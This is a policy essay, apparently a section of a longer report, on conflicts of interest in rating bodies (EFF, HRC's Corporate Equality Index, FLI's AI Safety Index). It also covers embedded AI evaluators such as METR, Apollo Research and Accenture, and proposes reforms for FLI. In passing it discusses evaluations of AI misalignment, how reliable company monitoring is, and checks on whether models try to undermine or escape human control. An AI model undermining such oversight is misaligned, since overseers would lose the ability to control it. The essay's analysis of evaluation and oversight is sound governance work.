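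EFF also gave companies credit for agreeing with it. One category each year covered a company's position on public policy, and in 2017 this was support for limiting a surveillance law that EFF wanted Congress to let expire. Apple missed that criterion but met the other four, so readers who think lobbying has no place in a privacy rating can see that it would otherwise have had a perfect score. They can't work out what a company's FLI grade would be without the superintelligence indicator.

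EFF received money from companies it rated. *Google and Facebook's new tactic in the tech wars* (Parloff, 2012) reported that Google paid EFF $1 million in 2011, about 17% of EFF's revenue. The money came from the settlement of a privacy lawsuit that EFF had not brought, and Google had helped choose the recipients. Facebook planned to pay EFF another $1 million under a similar settlement, which objectors were still challenging in court. Google had also given EFF about $25,000 voluntarily in 2010 and $18,000 in 2011.

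The settlements raised suspicion that companies were rewarding gentle critics. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, whose complaints had led regulators to act against both companies, wasn't on either list of proposed recipients, though a judge later added it to Google's. EFF insisted that it was independent and that companies attached no conditions to their gifts. On its 2015 donor page, *Thanks*, EFF invited businesses to become members, with levels at $1,000 and at $10,000 or more, and said it does not endorse companies.

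EFF's ratings don't obviously favour Google. Google got all six stars in 2014, but so did eight other companies. In 2015 it got only three, and Courthouse News reported that EFF criticised it for failing to improve its policy on telling users about requests. That is some evidence of independence, but EFF published its first ratings in the same year as Google's $1 million payment, so there are no ratings from before that year to compare.

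### The Corporate Equality Index

The Human Rights Campaign (HRC), an American LGBTQ+ rights group, has rated employers since 2002. Its foundation's Corporate Equality Index scores companies out of 100 on non-discrimination policies, benefits, workplace culture and social responsibility. Companies volunteer much of the evidence.

A high score is useful to a company. For example, the law firm Fenwick (2026) announced on its website that HRC had recognised it for the sixteenth year in a row.

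In the 2026 edition, 1,450 businesses took part (Parisi, 2026, *Human Rights Campaign's Equality Index sees a 65% decline in Fortune 500*). HRC gave 534 of them, or 37%, a perfect score of 100 (Todd, 2026, *New HRC Foundation Research Underscores Strength and Strain of Moment*). Among participants from the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, 108 of 131, or 82%, got 100.

So many perfect scores could mean that the index has led companies to improve, or that its criteria are too easy. Either way, the index can't show which of the 534 companies treats its staff best.

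HRC also accepts corporate sponsorship, including from companies it rates, which gives it the same kind of conflict of interest as Common Sense Media. American charities don't have to publish how much each donor gave, so it is hard to test whether sponsors get better scores. Such a test is harder still because favouritism can't raise a score that is already 100.

The number of Fortune 500 participants fell by 65% in a single year, from 377. The Advocate's *Ditching DEI is bad for employees and employers* (2026) describes pressure on companies from the Trump administration and conservative activists to end diversity programmes. Many of the companies that left hold federal contracts. The total number of participating businesses stayed about the same, so smaller ones must have replaced those that left.

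HRC says companies kept or expanded the policies its index measures, with no decline on any criterion, according to Hotspots Magazine's *More than half of Fortune 500 abandon HRC LGBTQ survey* (2026). If HRC looked only at companies that still take part, this is weak evidence that policies did not get worse overall. Suppose eight of ten companies have a policy, three of them drop it, and the five now without it leave the index. The share of participants with the policy rises from 80% to 100%, even though fewer companies have it.

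In the same HRC report, however, 39% of the American workers HRC surveyed said their employers had cut back diversity programmes, according to The Advocate. This doesn't strictly contradict the other finding, because those programmes cover more than the index does.

Opponents reject the index's purpose as well as its methods. The activist Robby Starbuck called it a "corporate social credit system", according to Fox Business' *DEI disclosure participation plummets among major companies as corporate pullback continues*. *The Corporate Equality Scorecard Nobody Asked for Is Finally in Retreat* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, compares it to a "protection racket". But the article relies on the index's figures, as analysed by the conservative watchdog 1792 Exchange.

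### Why opponents used some ratings

An advocacy group's opponents can use its rating when they can separate the facts from the group's judgment. A conservative voter can treat a 0 on the ADA's scorecard as a recommendation, because both sides accept the record of votes. 1792 Exchange similarly used HRC's participation figures as evidence of corporate retreat.

Checkable criteria make this possible, and published item scores let readers remove the parts they reject, as with Apple's missing star. Outside re-analysis also helps. Steiner's work gives someone who distrusts Freedom House a reason to be careful with its Cold War scores for American allies, which is more useful than distrusting every score. The adjusted ADA scores let researchers keep using a partisan group's data.

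Stable rules seem to matter less. The ADA changes its list of votes every year and EFF revised its criteria regularly, yet people kept using both ratings. But comparisons over time are misleading unless someone corrects for the changes.

The evidence for this pattern is thin. Four cases are too few to separate the effects of four features, and nobody has measured how often opponents use each rating. Popular ratings also attract more researchers, so re-analysis may result from wide use rather than cause it. The companies EFF rated had their own reasons to agree with it. In 2017, 21 of the 26 supported limits on the surveillance law, which was hurting their business abroad. There is little sign that EFF's real opponents, such as the agencies seeking the data, found the stars useful.

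The Corporate Equality Index is the hardest case to fit. Whether a company has a non-discrimination policy is about as easy to check as anything EFF measured, and hundreds of large companies took part until the political climate changed. Fox News' *Big business pulls back from LGBTQ corporate rankings* (2026) includes a complaint that HRC no longer publishes scores for individual items or names the members of its business advisory council. Less openness may have made the index easier to dismiss, but companies more likely left because of federal pressure.

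HRC's index depends on what companies submit, so they could damage it by leaving. EFF used only public documents, so a company that disliked its star rating could not withdraw. FLI also grades companies that refuse to cooperate, though with less evidence, as it did when xAI stopped answering its survey.

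## Would another kind of grader, or different rules, be more independent?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) can grade a company without its permission because it works mostly from public documents. An evaluator inside the company sees much more, but only on terms the company accepts. The table compares FLI's position with the main alternatives.

| Kind of grader | Access | Money | Outlook | Freedom to publish |
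|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign group, such as FLI | Public documents and a voluntary survey | Donors or an endowment | Public commitments on AI policy | Full |
| Non-profit evaluator inside a company | Internal models, records and staff | Donors, plus free use of models | Often socially close to the company's staff | The company can remove some information |
| Commercial auditor inside a company | Much the same | The company | May sell services that help clients use AI | Depends on the contract |
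| University team | Public documents and voluntary reports | Universities and research grants | Varied | Full |
| Government institute | Whatever companies agree to | Taxpayers | Depends partly on government policy | Depends on the government and its agreements |

### METR's access to Anthropic

METR is a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. They got laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

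Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes the condition that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it for money or operations. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. But AI companies give METR free use of their models, and it uses some of that access for its own research, so METR would be worse off if it lost a company's goodwill.

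Anthropic can't veto what the six evaluators publish. It can remove only certain information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. If METR thinks a cut goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*).

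These terms are much better than some that METR accepted earlier in the year. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. Anthropic still has stricter terms for some other evaluators. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

Critics doubt METR's independence on other grounds. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority at any time.

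The last point is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic grants the access voluntarily. The social ties matter too, but they would tend to make METR lenient, whereas FLI's campaigning would tend to make its grades harsh. Agreement between METR and FLI about a company is therefore better evidence than agreement between two campaign groups. It isn't conclusive, since people who evaluate catastrophic risks for a living probably share some of FLI's worries.

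### Whether access permits criticism

Five days after Anthropic announced the new arrangement, METR published a review carried out under older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic and kept all its conclusions.

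Anthropic had concluded in a report that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic and colleagues thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

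They also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these made its monitoring look weaker than it did from the public evidence. FLI's reviewers had only public documents and Anthropic's survey answers, so they may have been too generous about Anthropic's monitoring, one of the four indicators in Existential Safety. A campaign group can be too lenient because it relies on what companies publish, whatever its views.

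So the reviewers could criticise Anthropic severely even though it held a veto. But a veto means the public sees only the reviews a company doesn't block, and one critical review doesn't show how Anthropic would treat a worse one.

METR based a second review on a much deeper investigation, for which it received internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed staff. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for speeding up AI research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this review, a broader right than the one it announced in October. METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them.

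Anthropic used that right. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement that some of the findings that "most informed our conclusions about risk were redacted." Readers learned that METR thought Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but they didn't learn all of METR's reasons. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so allowing the report tested its tolerance for outside review. The October review was a stronger test, because investors may like to hear that a company is progressing twice as fast.

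Readers have to take something on trust from both graders. FLI publishes its evidence but withholds the individual grades. METR can't always show the evidence behind its published verdict.

Access also depends on consent, which limits comparisons between companies. In the pilot exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. The four companies that didn't answer FLI's 2026 survey have the four lowest scores in the Index, so a scorecard limited to companies that consent would probably leave out the worst ones.

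### OpenAI's four assessors

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The table covers the three newcomers and draws on those terms, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

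| Assessor | Task | Particular terms |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Apollo Research | Six people, for four months, checking whether models try to undermine human control | Can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work |
| Goodfire | Studying what happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

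METR plans to test OpenAI's monitoring and to study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.

Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI pays for the computing and must approve the staff Transluce sends. OpenAI also decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, though Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted report.

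The restriction on internal models could make the published results too favourable. A company may use a model internally for months before release, possibly with fewer safeguards. An outside warning would be most useful during that period. The board committee would learn of a serious problem with such a model, but the public wouldn't.

Apollo Research faces a different restriction. It can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This prevents Apollo from reporting gossip as fact, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of something embarrassing. Apollo can at least tell readers when that happens, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

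Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators employee-level access. Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz says Goodfire's role looks like contract work, which is a fair description because the project's main readers are OpenAI's own researchers. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an outside grader shouldn't count it as an independent assessment.

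### Auditors, universities and governments

Anthropic's commercial evaluator is the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. METR, which depends on donors, would struggle to match that budget. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, as *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out.

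On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators independent. They wanted evaluators to have no owners or governors from frontier AI companies, no other significant business with them, and no payment that depends on the findings (The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). Accenture appears to fail the second condition. Its fee may not depend on any single finding, but a firm that hopes to renew a large contract has reason not to upset the client.

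Reviewers for the AI Safety Index have complained that outside testing is less independent when companies pay for it, and the Future of Life Institute now asks companies about any "material commercial dependency".

Anthropic agrees that paying its own evaluator isn't ideal. In the long term, it wants the money to come from governments or a pooled fund. The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors supports pooled payment, although it also included random assignment and surprise checks. A pooled fund would stop a company from rewarding a lenient evaluator with another contract, but the company would still control access.

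Even a well-funded auditor with full access would have few standards to check a company against. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify. Researchers also lack settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). An accountant can compare a company's books with accounting rules, but an AI auditor has to decide what would be safe enough, as FLI's reviewers do, and may have to keep some of the reasons secret.

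AVERI, a non-profit that the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, promotes audits and develops standards for them, but doesn't publish a rival scorecard. At its launch, its funders included foundations and current and former employees of AI companies, though not executives. That rule keeps out the companies' own money, but employees who own shares also have an interest in the results. AVERI also campaigns for outside audits, which is a position on what companies should do, though a milder one than support for a ban on superintelligence.

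University teams don't need a company's approval to publish, and the Stanford transparency index has the most consistent scoring of any AI grader. But its researchers see little that the companies don't choose to disclose, and some may also want jobs at those companies. OpenAI's protocols for its own assessors include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which usually restrict people from moving directly between assessing a company and working for it. A university index could adopt a similar rule, but a year's ban on working in the industry would discourage some of the best-qualified researchers from joining.

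A government institute doesn't need company money. Britain's AISI publicly reported an incident during its own tests of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). But AISI relies on companies' cooperation, as its incomplete check of GPT-5.5 showed.

A regulator with legal powers could demand documents and punish companies that refused, so it would not need their consent. But it would also be open to political pressure, because governments want their own AI companies to succeed and care about matters other than safety testing. FLI reports that the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release in June, citing national security. The administration has also encouraged companies to police themselves. An election could therefore change a regulator's standards without any new evidence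 about the companies.

Replacing FLI with any of these graders would fix some problems and create others. It would be more useful for them to work alongside FLI. METR can investigate matters that FLI has to accept without checking, but some companies would never give METR access, and FLI can still grade them.

### Reforms a campaign group could adopt

FLI could also make its grades more independent without giving up its campaigns. The table lists eight possible reforms.

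| Reform | Bias it addresses | Main cost | Does any AI grader do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish each reviewer's grades | Individual severity, halo effects | Exposes reviewers to pressure | Not for a panel |
| Publish declarations of interest | Hidden financial and personal ties | Some loss of privacy | Partly: the Stanford team and SaferAI have disclosed particular ties |
| Let an outside body choose criteria and reviewers | Choices that suit the campaign | Delay and loss of control | No, though outsiders review Stanford's indicators |
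| Add qualified sceptics | Shared beliefs about the danger | Hard to recruit | Stanford has one on its advisory board, but not as a scorer |
| Separate facts from judgements | Opinions affecting plain facts | No single headline grade | Stanford scores only disclosure |
| Fix weights in advance | Weights chosen to fit an expected grade | Less room for expertise | Stanford and SaferAI do; FLI does only between domains |
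| Drop credit for endorsing the grader's statements | Rewarding agreement with the grader | Removes one possible sign of caution | Stanford's index has no such credit; FLI's does |
| Print companies' replies | Mistakes and one-sided evidence | Delay, and space for public relations | Stanford considers replies before publication |

FLI could easily make two of these changes. It could stop grading companies on whether they endorse its superintelligence statement, but still list who signed. It could also publish each reviewer's interests, covering jobs, grants, shares, paid advice and open letters. It should do the same for its staff and directors, because the staff choose the evidence and one director has invested in Anthropic. Readers could then take these ties into account, though disclosure wouldn't remove any bias.

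Publishing individual grades is harder, because confidentiality protects reviewers. A professor who publicly fails a company may later need access to its models for research. OpenAI's subpoenas to Encode show that a company's lawyers can make criticism expensive. A reviewer known for giving xAI a B might also lose standing among people who worry about AI. If grades were published under their names, reviewers could adjust them to suit whichever group they fear more.

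FLI could publish the grades under code letters instead. If each reviewer kept the same letter in all six domains, outsiders could measure how harshly each reviewer graded and look for halo effects, where one person's grades for a company are too similar across domains. But reviewers grade the domains that match their expertise, so readers might identify a governance specialist from the domains alone. Changing the letters between domains would protect reviewers better, but outsiders could no longer check for halo effects.

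A safer first step would be for FLI to publish each company's highest, lowest and median grades in each domain. FLI already has the numbers, and it could let an outside statistician run the remaining checks under a confidentiality agreement.

Separating facts from judgements would help readers who disagree with the panel about AI. Four of the ten indicators in Information Sharing record whether a company signed or submitted something, and four of the nine in Current Harms are benchmark results. Staff could score these eight and leave the panel to judge adequacy. A company that published a useless plan might then advertise its good factual score, so FLI would have to print both results together.

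Fixing the weights in advance prevents a reviewer from choosing them after seeing which company they help. Many weightings are defensible, so a reviewer could otherwise honestly settle on the one that fits a general impression of the company.

The usual objection to a formula is that it leaves out experts' judgment about which evidence matters. FLI could keep most of that judgment by asking each reviewer to submit personal weights before reading the evidence and to explain any later change in writing. Reviewers would still disagree about what matters, but they couldn't adjust their priorities to suit one company without leaving a record.

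Qualified sceptics would test the panel's shared assumptions and might notice disputed claims treated as fact in a grading sheet. But adding people only for balance gives whoever picks them a way to set the grades. Suppose two sceptics had joined the seven reviewers in July 2026 and graded every company a full letter higher than the others did in every domain. Each score would have risen by 2/9, or 0.22 points, and five of the nine companies would have got a better letter grade. Four sceptics would have raised the scores by 0.36 points.

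FLI should choose sceptics who know the evidence on AI safety and can say what would change their minds, and should ask the same of worried reviewers. It should also publish the two groups' grades separately. Sceptics could be difficult to recruit, because a critic of FLI may not want to lend credibility to its Index or do weeks of unpaid work for it.

FLI should print companies' replies next to their grades. Mistral's complaint about open models reached the public through a news agency, so people who read only the Index don't see it. FLI could send each company its grading sheet before the panel starts, correct factual mistakes and log every change. After the grading, it could print a reply of up to 300 words from each company. This would add a few weeks, and some companies would fill the space with slogans, but companies would have little chance to negotiate their grades.

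Graders could log changes the way METR (2026) did. When Anthropic planned to revise its February risk report, METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. Readers can see how METR's opinion changed after the company responded.

An outside body, such as a university consortium or a professional society, could choose the criteria and reviewers. This would be the biggest change, and the only one that deals directly with FLI's influence over what the Index measures. SaferAI's indicators for Safety Frameworks are a small step in this direction, although SaferAI's outlook is similar to FLI's. If FLI picks the outside body, it could pick one that agrees with it, so the body should include people nominated by insurers, consumer groups and the graded companies, with no group holding a majority.

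FLI would then be paying for grades that might undermine its own campaigns, and it could be tempted to stop paying after an edition it disliked. Its endowment lets it afford a long commitment, so it could promise the money for several editions at once, as Buterin did for FLI, with no way to take it back.
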